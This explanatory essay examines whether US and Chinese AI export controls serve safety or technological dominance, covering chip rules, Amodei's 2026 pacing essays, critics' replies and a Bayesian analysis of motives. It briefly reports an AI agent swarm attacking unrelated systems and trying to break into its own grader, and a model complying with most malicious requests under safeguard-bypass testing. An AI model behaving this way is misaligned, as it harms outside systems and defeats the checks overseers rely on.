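# AI safety as a cover for technological dominance: the charge and the evidence

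## What is being restricted and what the words mean

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on equipment and know-how held by a few countries, which have increasingly restricted others' access since 2022. The United States requires licences for exports of its best AI chips to China and many other countries, and for less than three weeks in June 2026 it applied a similar rule to two American AI models. In October 2026, China, the main target of the American rules, proposed limits on exports of its own AI technology. Both governments cite national security, and some defenders of the American limits add that they make AI safer. Critics in China, in poorer countries and in the West suspect that these reasons are a cover for a wish to stay ahead. Assessing that suspicion requires defining some terms, because people on every side use the word "security" for quite different aims.

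### What a state can withhold

Chips have drawn the most rules. AI developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on access to AI infrastructure, reports that training one large model takes tens of thousands of the best GPUs running together for weeks or months, and that Nvidia, a Californian company, has about 80% of the market for training chips. AMD, also American, sells competing ones. Factories in Taiwan manufacture both companies' designs. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory that sits beside the processor and comes largely from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Chinese firms could still buy that memory in bulk until the United States restricted it in December 2024, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an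 analysis by the think tank CSIS.

Governments also restrict chipmaking machines, because a country that cannot buy chips might make its own. The United States shares control of these machines with its allies. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông (2025), a Vietnamese research site, names ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan among the equipment makers that the American campaign has reached. ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the non-partisan research staff of the US Congress, reports that Beijing has answered American controls with limits on its exports of germanium, gallium and rare earth magnets.

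A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers publish their weights, and no government can recall them after that. The leading American companies do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so a government that wants to withhold those models need only forbid a handful of firms to send the files abroad.

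Most users never handle the model weights. They send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's computers, through an application programming interface (API). The developer can end this access at any moment, whereas a chip that has reached a foreign data centre stays there. In June 2026 the US government issued an order to the AI company Anthropic that covered both the models and access to them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this step unprecedented. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to offer a new model only to vetted partners.

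Customers can rent chips as well as models over the internet. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly 65% of the world market for cloud services, and a Chinese company barred from importing a GPU may be able to rent one in a third country. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency in charge of export controls, set out to close that route. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

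Finally, a state can lack a seat in the bodies that write the rules. No licence governs this; the members of each body decide whom to invite and when. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines who took part in the main treaties, standards and summits. By July 2025, sixteen countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. None came from what Okolo and Raji call the Global Majority, though Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped to draft it. Britain, South Korea and France led the early high-level meetings on AI safety. Participation is more balanced at UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, but its recommendation on AI ethics, which addresses 194 member states, is not binding.

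### Terms for the technology, the rules and the countries

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can stop qualifying within months. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. American officials have recently begun writing "super intelligence" where others write "AI". In the November 2026 announcement, the phrase refers to advanced computing chips and servers that already exist.

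An export control is a legal rule that forbids supplying certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, or requires a licence to do so. The main American statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), is to protect national security by restricting exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. The Act covers "dual-use" items such as AI chips, which have both civilian and military applications.

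The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system, and a few of its tools recur throughout the debate:

- Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to overcome it. Some lawyers regard this as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, officials start from no fixed answer.
- The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose suppliers need a licence.
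- The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology or equipment. Through it Washington can reach a factory in Taiwan or South Korea.
- An "is-informed" letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The Commerce Department used such a letter for the order to Anthropic.

An export need not cross a border, either. The June 2026 letter covered foreign employees of Anthropic itself.

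An incumbent state is one that already hosts frontier AI developers or controls inputs they need. The United States is the chief example. An excluded state is one that incumbents deny full access to frontier chips, models or the decisions about them. China is both. American rules keep the best chips from it, and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that China's own draft rules would ban exports of core technology, including that of large models trained on sensitive national data.

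Countries are excluded to different degrees. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand are on good terms with Washington, but since November 2026 exporters have needed licences to send them advanced chips. The official reason is the risk that the chips will be sent on to places under stricter control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

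The Global South is a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", for countries in those regions that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. Neither term covers the same countries as "excluded state". Singapore is rich but faces licence requirements, and many poor countries would have few frontier chips even without export controls, because they lack money, data centres and internet connections. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, according to figures Okolo and Raji cite.

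### Safety, national security and dominance

A government that withholds a chip or a model may be pursuing any of three aims, or several together.

A safety motive is the aim of preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control that would harm people in any country. Suppose a new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A government acting for safety would want to keep the model from careless or malicious users everywhere, including its own citizens.

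A national security motive is the aim of denying a rival a military or intelligence advantage. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Washington oversaw new releases more closely in 2026 out of concern that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. A government with this concern worries about who holds the capability, so it can be content for its own intelligence services to use the same model.

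A dominance motive is the aim of keeping an economic or political lead for its own sake. For example, a government might refuse to sell chips to a friendly country so that companies there have to keep renting compute from cloud firms in the government's own country. The refusal doesn't make accidents less likely or weaken an enemy, but it preserves the cloud firms' income and the other country's dependence on them.

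Real documents often combine these aims. The Congressional Research Service summarises American chip policy since 2018 as an effort to sustain the lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's competitive capabilities, "including in defense and intelligence". A lead can also be a means to safety. The Cairo Review relates an argument that a country a few years ahead of its rivals has extra time to develop AI carefully. Under the definitions used here, someone who wants the lead only for that extra time has a safety motive, even though the policy may look like a bid for dominance.

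### Why an export ban is an odd kind of protectionism

Critics often call AI restrictions protectionist. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes protectionists as people who want the government to ensure that domestic producers dominate the domestic market. Their usual tools are tariffs (taxes on imports), quotas and subsidies, which work differently from an export ban.

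Take a chipmaker that sells 70 chips at home and 30 abroad. If its government puts a tariff on foreign chips, competing imports cost more, so the chipmaker can raise its own price and its customers at home pay the difference. If the government instead bans exports, the chipmaker loses its 30 foreign sales. It has to find buyers at home for those chips, probably at a lower price, or make fewer of them. Customers at home gain, since more chips are on offer to them, and customers abroad go without. (Where buyers at home are already queuing for every chip, the chipmaker may lose very little, and the queue simply gets shorter.)

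A tariff helps domestic sellers and hurts domestic buyers, while an export ban tends to do the reverse. If a ban on chip exports protects anyone at home, it protects AI developers and cloud companies, whose foreign competitors then have fewer chips. One American rule explicitly protects domestic chip customers. Companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to customers in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

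The export controls cost American and allied firms significant business. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, an essay on the policy's logic, cites this loss as evidence of how much Washington cares about the competition in AI. Nvidia has clearly wanted to keep its Chinese customers. After the first controls, it sold them a version of its chips with slower links between processors, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which kept the chips under the legal threshold.

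An export ban can protect producers in the country it targets. Chinese chipmakers no longer have to compete with Nvidia's best products at home, much as if Beijing had imposed a steep tariff. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts expect demand for cheap AI services to speed the shift to domestic chips. It quotes no one in Washington who intends to protect Chinese chipmakers.

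The economic term "beggar thy neighbour" fits export bans better than "protectionism" does. Joan Robinson used it in 1937 for policies that aim to benefit one nation at the expense of the rest, and Aaronson thinks one could argue that American AI policy towards China fits that description. She adds that export restrictions may later hurt the country that imposes them, because they can leave a few giant firms in control of its home market, with less reason to innovate.

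Some measures mix the two forms. In January 2026 the United States began to allow H200 sales to China and put a 25% import tariff on such chips. The tariff reaches chips bound for China because they must pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan. It exempts so many domestic uses that, according to the Congressional Research Service, it may apply only to chips that are then re-exported. It would then work as a charge on exports.

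### Digital colonialism and green protectionism

Critics use "digital colonialism" to describe a relation in which poorer countries supply data, labour and markets while foreign firms own the technology. Michael Kwet did much to popularise the term with his work on the power of American technology companies in the Global South. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias popularised a related term, "data colonialism", which emphasises the taking of data from everyday life. Okolo and Raji draw on Kwet when they argue that Western companies use their lead in technology to control markets in poorer countries, and that local innovators often suffer as a result. This complaint differs from the one about export bans. A country that can buy everything it asks for from foreign companies can still suffer digital colonialism, because it does not own the technology.

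Green protectionism means trade barriers that a government justifies on environmental grounds but that others suspect of shielding domestic producers. The accusation resembles the one about AI safety, but it usually concerns barriers to imports.

### The main restrictions, October 2022 to December 2026

The entries up to August 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service's chronology unless another source is cited. In several of them, a government loosens its own rules.

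- October 2022: The United States requires licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- September 2023: The Netherlands adds limits on exports of chipmaking machines, as Aaronson records.
- October 2023: The United States extends its controls to chips redesigned for China to fall just under the 2022 thresholds.
- December 2024: The United States adds high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 Chinese and China-linked entities on the Entity List.
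- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights in three tiers of countries.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.
- July 2025: The United States drops new licence requirements on chip design software after China agrees to resume licensing rare earth magnets.
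- August 2025: The United States approves sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: The United States moves the more powerful H200 to case-by-case review, with the 25% tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain licences before foreigners may use its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown reported.
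- 30 June 2026: Anthropic announces that the department has lifted the order, as Thomas and colleagues reported.
- 16 October 2026: China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies but leaves out access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: The United States restricts remote access to chips, adds licences for five countries and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

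## Who says safety is a cover, and how the accused reply

In September 2026, the accusation that safety is a cover for dominance focused on one essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Within a week, Chinese officials, a Chinese state newspaper and several American commentators had attacked it, though they did not all accuse him of the same thing.

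### The September 2026 exchange

Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Since the summer, he wrote, AI had advanced much faster because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and had tried to break into the program that graded its work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two, he argued, would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

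His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

Amodei drew criticism for arguing that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his reasons. Amodei argued that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the "alignment risks" (the risks of losing control of an AI system) that American companies are avoiding. He added that even if nothing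 went wrong, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei therefore wanted Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them from the United States. He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If companies and the government did this well, he expected America's lead to widen "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But he wrote that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China". By his account, the two requests are compatible because a longer lead gives American companies more time to be careful.

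China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, kept to general terms on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. A blunter editorial in the Global Times conceded that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but called it a "Cold War playbook". The editorial said the real aim was to curb China's AI, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance, according to the passages in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

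The editorial treats Amodei and Washington as one actor, but they disagreed about a slowdown. That same weekend President Trump brushed aside the calls for one. "We're leading China in AI," he said, adding that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei also wanted the lead, but partly to make a slowdown possible.

A second dispute, over distillation, was already under way. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers, so that the second gains some of the first's abilities without the cost of developing them. Days before the essay appeared, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA had accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the claims as smears, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations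 and smears*.

The Commerce Ministry answered at more length on 9 September, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly in computing power and data, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. (The Next Web later presented nearly the same words as the ministry's reply to Amodei. Xinhua had carried them three days before his essay appeared.)

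Shultz, who is no defender of Beijing, also considers distillation a commercial concern, not the national security threat Amodei describes. One possible safety argument against distillation is that the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. That argument applies equally to American companies that distil models, but the American advisory was about Chinese developers.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that each government wants to make sure the other can't hold a technological chokepoint over it. If Washington asks China to cooperate on frontier safety while denying it frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

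A small part of the answer came within weeks, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't require either side to share chips. In the same November essay he repeated that he favours coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so the combination that had annoyed Beijing was deliberate.

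### Containment

Chinese officials and scholars usually accuse the United States of containment, meaning that it uses security as a reason to hold back a rival's development in general. Their fullest official statement comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who published an article on the risks of AI the day after Amodei's essay appeared. A summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), sets out six risks, the fourth of which is monopoly. Chen says that certain countries use their advantages in theory, model design and compute to restrict others in the name of national security. He says they do this through entity lists, technology controls, control of industry standards and closed-source ecosystems.

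Chen objects to the phrase "national security". National security is the openly stated purpose of American export law, so critics can dispute the law without showing that a safety claim hides another motive. They can argue instead that the security reason has been stretched too far, as Xi Jinping did in a July speech, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The Global Times editorial makes a different accusation, that talk of *safety* hides containment, which fits Amodei's essay better than it fits the chip rules.

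In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, says American politicians worry that China will catch up if they slow down or regulate. He says they therefore focus more on containing China, and safety may lose out. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying. The article cites Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety and that losing the American edge would be a national security threat. Johnson also said that AI needs guardrails, but a politician who argues so openly for keeping the American lead is hardly using safety to hide that goal.

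Other Chinese scholars point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Chinese open-source models challenge Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers, and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect his company. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. In his account, this raises the company's political importance, makes entry harder for competitors and lifts its valuation. A state newspaper chose these experts, but their reasoning can be assessed separately from its source.

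Defenders of the controls reply that the dangers cross borders. A swarm of agents that seized the internet would harm people everywhere, no matter which country's lab built it. Chen accepts much of this. He names two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that software can now find security flaws and chain them into attacks at industrial speed, posing serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A shared danger gives everyone a reason to take care, but it doesn't by itself show that one country should keep the best chips.

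Amodei supplies that premise when he says that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are preventing. Some evidence supports it. Anthropic warned in a May 2026 policy paper that a close race would erode safety standards. According to The Decoder (2026), the paper reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations, and that one DeepSeek model had complied with 94% of malicious requests when an American government centre tested it using common techniques for getting round safeguards. But a laboratory can test its models without publishing the results, and one model's score is weak evidence of how a whole country's developers compare with their American rivals. Shultz also doubts that American companies are preventing such risks. In the week of Shultz's article, OpenAI admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its own models.

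The other common reply is that the controls target military use. But AI chips have both military and civilian uses, so a government that denies them to a rival's army also denies them to the rival's hospitals and online shops, even if it sincerely wants to restrict only the army.

In *The Race to What?*, a response to the essay, the American debate teacher Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States must keep up with China militarily, but objects that Amodei skips most of the steps between "China leads in AI" and "China dominates democracies". Different countries could lead in cyberattack, robotics, benchmark scores and getting AI into factories. Besides AI, drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units to fly them. A specific gap would persuade Bauschard, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. That seems a fair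 standard for anyone who defends a chip rule on military grounds.

### Dependence on foreign technology

Critics of digital colonialism object to dependence on foreign owners, whether or not anyone bans exports. Some advocates of American leadership describe that dependence as a goal. Anthropic's May paper sketches two futures for 2028. In the better one, democracies hold a commanding lead in the quality, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI. The Decoder summarises that future as one in which American AI is the backbone of the global economy and democracies shape the norms. An opinion writer in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, wants that dependence and attacks Anthropic, complaining that export controls alone "cannot make the world dependent on American technology". The writer wants American companies to win over foreign developers, businesses and governments.

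The Daily Wire's remark exposes a conflict between two of the accusations. Strict bans push excluded countries to build their own industry, while generous exports can deepen their dependence. A critic can object to both without contradiction, because the critic wants access and ownership together. No change in licensing rules can deliver that combination, which takes money, training and electricity.

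China presents itself as the alternative. The Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said in June that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). In July, at the first session of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the Chinese envoy Jia Guide called China a pioneer in helping other countries build AI capacity. Xi has called for a governance framework among Global South countries. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many models. A government in Africa or Latin America can download one and run it without anyone's permission, though it would still need chips and the next version of the model. In Anthropic's worse future, Huawei's data centres win customers around the world with models that are cheaper and good enough, and those customers would still depend on a foreign supplier.

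Poorer countries also don't share a single grievance that Beijing could voice for them. Simpler chip licences would directly help Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia but would do little for a country where most people are still offline. Mexico and Uruguay helped to draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, so they can't complain that they were excluded from the negotiations. India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, where Amodei spoke, and months later had its own reasons to worry about losing access to American models.

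Amodei answers the charge of domination by arguing that democracies should set the pace, because authoritarian governments would use AI for repression. This may persuade people who fear Chinese surveillance, but it is less likely to persuade a democracy that has no frontier company. In his plan, "frontier AI companies within democratic countries" agree on standards and speed limits, which for now leaves out nearly all of the world's democracies. Their governments join at the last step, when democracies negotiate with authoritarian states, and by then the companies may already have settled the standards.

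### Controls aimed at the wrong thing

Other critics take the dangers seriously but think the restrictions don't address them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls largely to two sources. One is compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware, combined with the gradual choice of China as the main target. The other is the belief that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI wins.

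Compute governance could have covered any company that trains a very large model, at home or abroad, instead of being used to keep chips from China. Chips are physical and countable and come from a few factories, so a government could use them to find and supervise these companies. A rule that applies mainly to one foreign country leaves out the heaviest users of compute, who are American, and this is a large gap in a safety measure.

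Compute is also a rough measure of danger. A specialised model trained on a modest number of chips might be more dangerous than a far larger one if it could help someone design a weapon. Thresholds also encourage companies to design around them, as Nvidia did when it redesigned a chip for China.

Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, defended the focus on chips without claiming that compute equals danger. Chhabra said that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant *controllable* factor that could let China close the gap. Governments can stop a shipment of chips but can't confiscate an idea for a better algorithm. This is a reasonable argument about effectiveness, but its goal is to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI", and it gives critics who doubt that the lead makes anyone safer no reason to change their minds.

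In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei himself proposes using compute differently, as a threshold above which an independent party would test any model. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A model that passes could go on sale. A chip ban includes no such test, so it blocks a buyer in a restricted country whether the buyer plans to train a model for cyberattacks or one that forecasts floods.

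Bauschard goes further and suggests that pursuing a lead may itself be dangerous. A 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. Chinese leaders could see a growing American lead as a sign that their time to act was running out. Nobody can test this in advance, and China's leaders have not said they reason this way. But anyone who justifies chip controls as a safety measure has to count the risk of war among their effects.

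### Capture by the leading companies

"Regulatory capture" usually means that an industry has got its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Critics of the AI companies mean more specifically that the leading companies ask for regulation because it will hurt their competitors more than themselves. Suppose a compulsory safety test costs $10 million. A company with billions in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank may give up. If the rule also bans the publication of powerful models, companies that sell access to closed models lose some of their cheapest rivals.

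Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor, read Amodei's essay this way, writing that it made the case for ending open source and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". People's Daily Online repeated his post. The Daily Wire similarly claims that Anthropic uses export controls to justify a wider set of rules that would "entrench its own position".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this suspicion but wants the opposite remedy. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and allows that the concern may be genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself. Some critics who see capture want fewer rules, while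 others want rules that the companies do not help write.

Amodei wrote in September that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. His main defence is that he asks for rules that bind his own company. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety practices. The June essay also proposed that the American government should be able to block a model if independent tests show it is too dangerous, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In November Amodei also proposed speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors.

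This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that safety talk is only a way to restrict foreigners, because a government that wanted only supremacy would have little reason to let a regulator block its best company's newest product. It answers the charge of capture less well, because a rule that binds everyone can still suit the leader, who stays ahead if all companies slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both welcomed the proposal, which makes a private scheme for Anthropic's benefit less likely, but the plan could still suit all of the leading American companies.

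Rules that bind American companies don't answer the charge of containment either. Boris Babic and Brian Wong wrote in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic stresses safety at home while Amodei promotes the story of an arms race abroad. A government could adopt both positions, and China would then face American companies that were more carefully regulated and further ahead.

Anthropic can also point to business it has turned down. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue, or part of its commercial lead, for its mission. But a company that only feared Chinese competitors would also want to deny them its models, so the refusal fits Xiao Qian's commercial reading about as well as Amodei's.

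### What the accusers want

The accusers have interests of their own. Chinese AI companies, which the Commerce Ministry was defending, would gain from better chips and from the freedom to distil American models. Chen's ministry protects the Communist Party's hold on power. The first risk on his list, which few people outside China would call an AI safety problem, is that "hostile forces" will use AI to spread rumours and threaten China's political system.

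Beijing also warns about AI while refusing to slow down (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists Chen's proposals, which include a platform for monitoring risks, stricter security reviews and new laws on AI research and use. He also wants more research into chips and software and says that China firmly opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". A month later China proposed export controls of its own. None of this proves that Chen's warnings are insincere, because a government can fear a technology and still want more of it. The United States behaves in much the same way.

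Having an interest doesn't make an accusation false, but it is a reason to check how well the accusers understand the people they accuse. Zhang (2026) argues in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that analysts in Beijing look at balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American executives do, and so often miss sincere belief. In the summer of 2026 she told a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei thinks democracy is the better system, AI will bring enormous power, and democracies should therefore keep the lead. The acquaintance was baffled that there was nothing more to it.

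Some people on the Chinese side are sincere too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared post in September that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone. He feared that a few companies would control most resources and leave everybody else with weak models. He distrusted Anthropic so much that he compared its control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu also regretted that AI would soon match him at the work he loved. He said he kept going because other companies would build the models anyway, which is close to the reason Amodei gives for not slowing down any further.

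## Why the same restriction can come from either motive

Amodei's critics and defenders can agree on every detail of the American chip rules and still disagree about the reasons for them. A government that fears the misuse of AI and a government that wants to stay ahead would both ban sales of their best chips to a rival, so the ban alone is weak evidence of either motive. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two different motives predict the same visible behaviour.

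### How two motives lead to one ban

Suppose a company in a rival country orders 100,000 chips from the country that makes the best AI chips. A minister worried about safety would refuse because no outsider can inspect what the company trains, and it may release a model that helps amateurs make a virus. A minister who wants to keep an economic lead would also refuse, because the chips would train competing models. Both would later want to restrict chipmaking machines, pursue smugglers and press allies to join in, since the ban serves neither aim if the rival can get chips another way. An observer could therefore watch these steps for years without learning which motive was behind them.

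Safety and dominance motives are especially hard to tell apart when rules are based on compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American officials never defined the "weaponization" of AI that they wanted to prevent. Officials instead controlled what they could count. President Biden's executive order on AI cited biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it singled out models by size and training computation, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and therefore to both its danger and its commercial value, so either motive could have led to that threshold.

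Official explanations don't help much, because both ministers would give the same one. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a state that wants to avoid opposition has an incentive to attribute an unfriendly act to whichever goal the other side minds least. China could be seeking control of the South China Sea to gain natural resources, regional military power or control of shipping, or to satisfy a national claim. The United States cares a great deal about shipping and little about Chinese national identity, so China gains by citing identity, whether or not that is its real reason. Similarly, Nazi Germany told the Allies in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

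Yoder compares the observer's problem to an equation with two unknowns. The observer can't work out how hostile a state's goals are without knowing which goal prompted the act. For AI, this suggests that a government withholding chips would find safety an attractive reason to give, since people in the excluded country don't want accidents either. But a sincere government would give the same reason, so an observer shouldn't treat an appeal to safety as a sign of bad faith.

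### Putting numbers on suspicion

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far an observer should change a belief after seeing an act. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 1 means a probability of 50% and 3 to 1 means 75%. Write S for a safety motive, D for a dominance motive and E for the act. Then

P(S | E) / P(D | E) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | D)]

The odds of a safety motive against a dominance motive after the act equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the act under a safety motive divided by its probability under a dominance motive.

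Suppose an observer thinks safety and dominance are equally likely motives, then sees a state restrict chip sales to a rival. If a state would do this with probability 0.9 under either motive, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the probability they assign to the safety motive stays at 50%.

The state then sells the restricted chips to the rival for a fee, as the United States agreed to do with one Nvidia chip in August 2025. Suppose a state with a safety motive would do this with probability 0.1, since a fee doesn't prevent accidents. A state with a dominance motive would do it with probability 0.6, since the sale earns money and keeps the customer dependent. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth. The odds of a safety motive become 1 to 6, so its probability falls to one seventh, or about 14%.

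These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and the answer is sensitive to them. If officials sincerely concerned about safety might often judge a particular chip harmless, the 0.1 could be 0.3, and confidence in the safety motive would fall only to 33%. The starting point also matters, so two people can reason correctly from the same sale and still disagree. Someone who was 80% confident in the safety motive would still be 40% confident after the sale, while someone who began at 20% would drop to 4%.

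A second sale should count as weaker evidence against a safety motive than the first. A government that has sold one chip has already shown that it is willing to sell, so another sale is less surprising under any motive. Multiplying by one sixth again would therefore put the probability of a safety motive too low, at under 3%.

The two motives may not make a ban equally likely. A government seeking dominance may prefer to sell, so that foreign companies come to rely on its technology, as some advocates of American leadership want. If the probability of a ban were 0.8 under a safety motive and 0.5 under a dominance motive, seeing a ban should raise belief in the safety motive from 50% to about 62%. Critics who treat every ban as a sign of dominance need to explain why a state seeking dominance would turn customers away.

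People also base their conclusions on different acts. The Global Times focused on the chip controls in Amodei's September essay and saw containment, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, saw the slowdown as help for Beijing.

### What a third motive changes

The calculation so far leaves out national security. Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the three motives a one-third chance, and all three make a ban equally likely. The ban again leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the probability that safety is the motive is now 33% instead of 50% because there is a third possible explanation.

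A government worried about a rival's army would usually refuse to allow the sale for a fee, but it might agree if it thought the chip was too weak to matter or wanted the rival to depend on a supplier it could cut off. We can put the probability that it would agree at 0.3.

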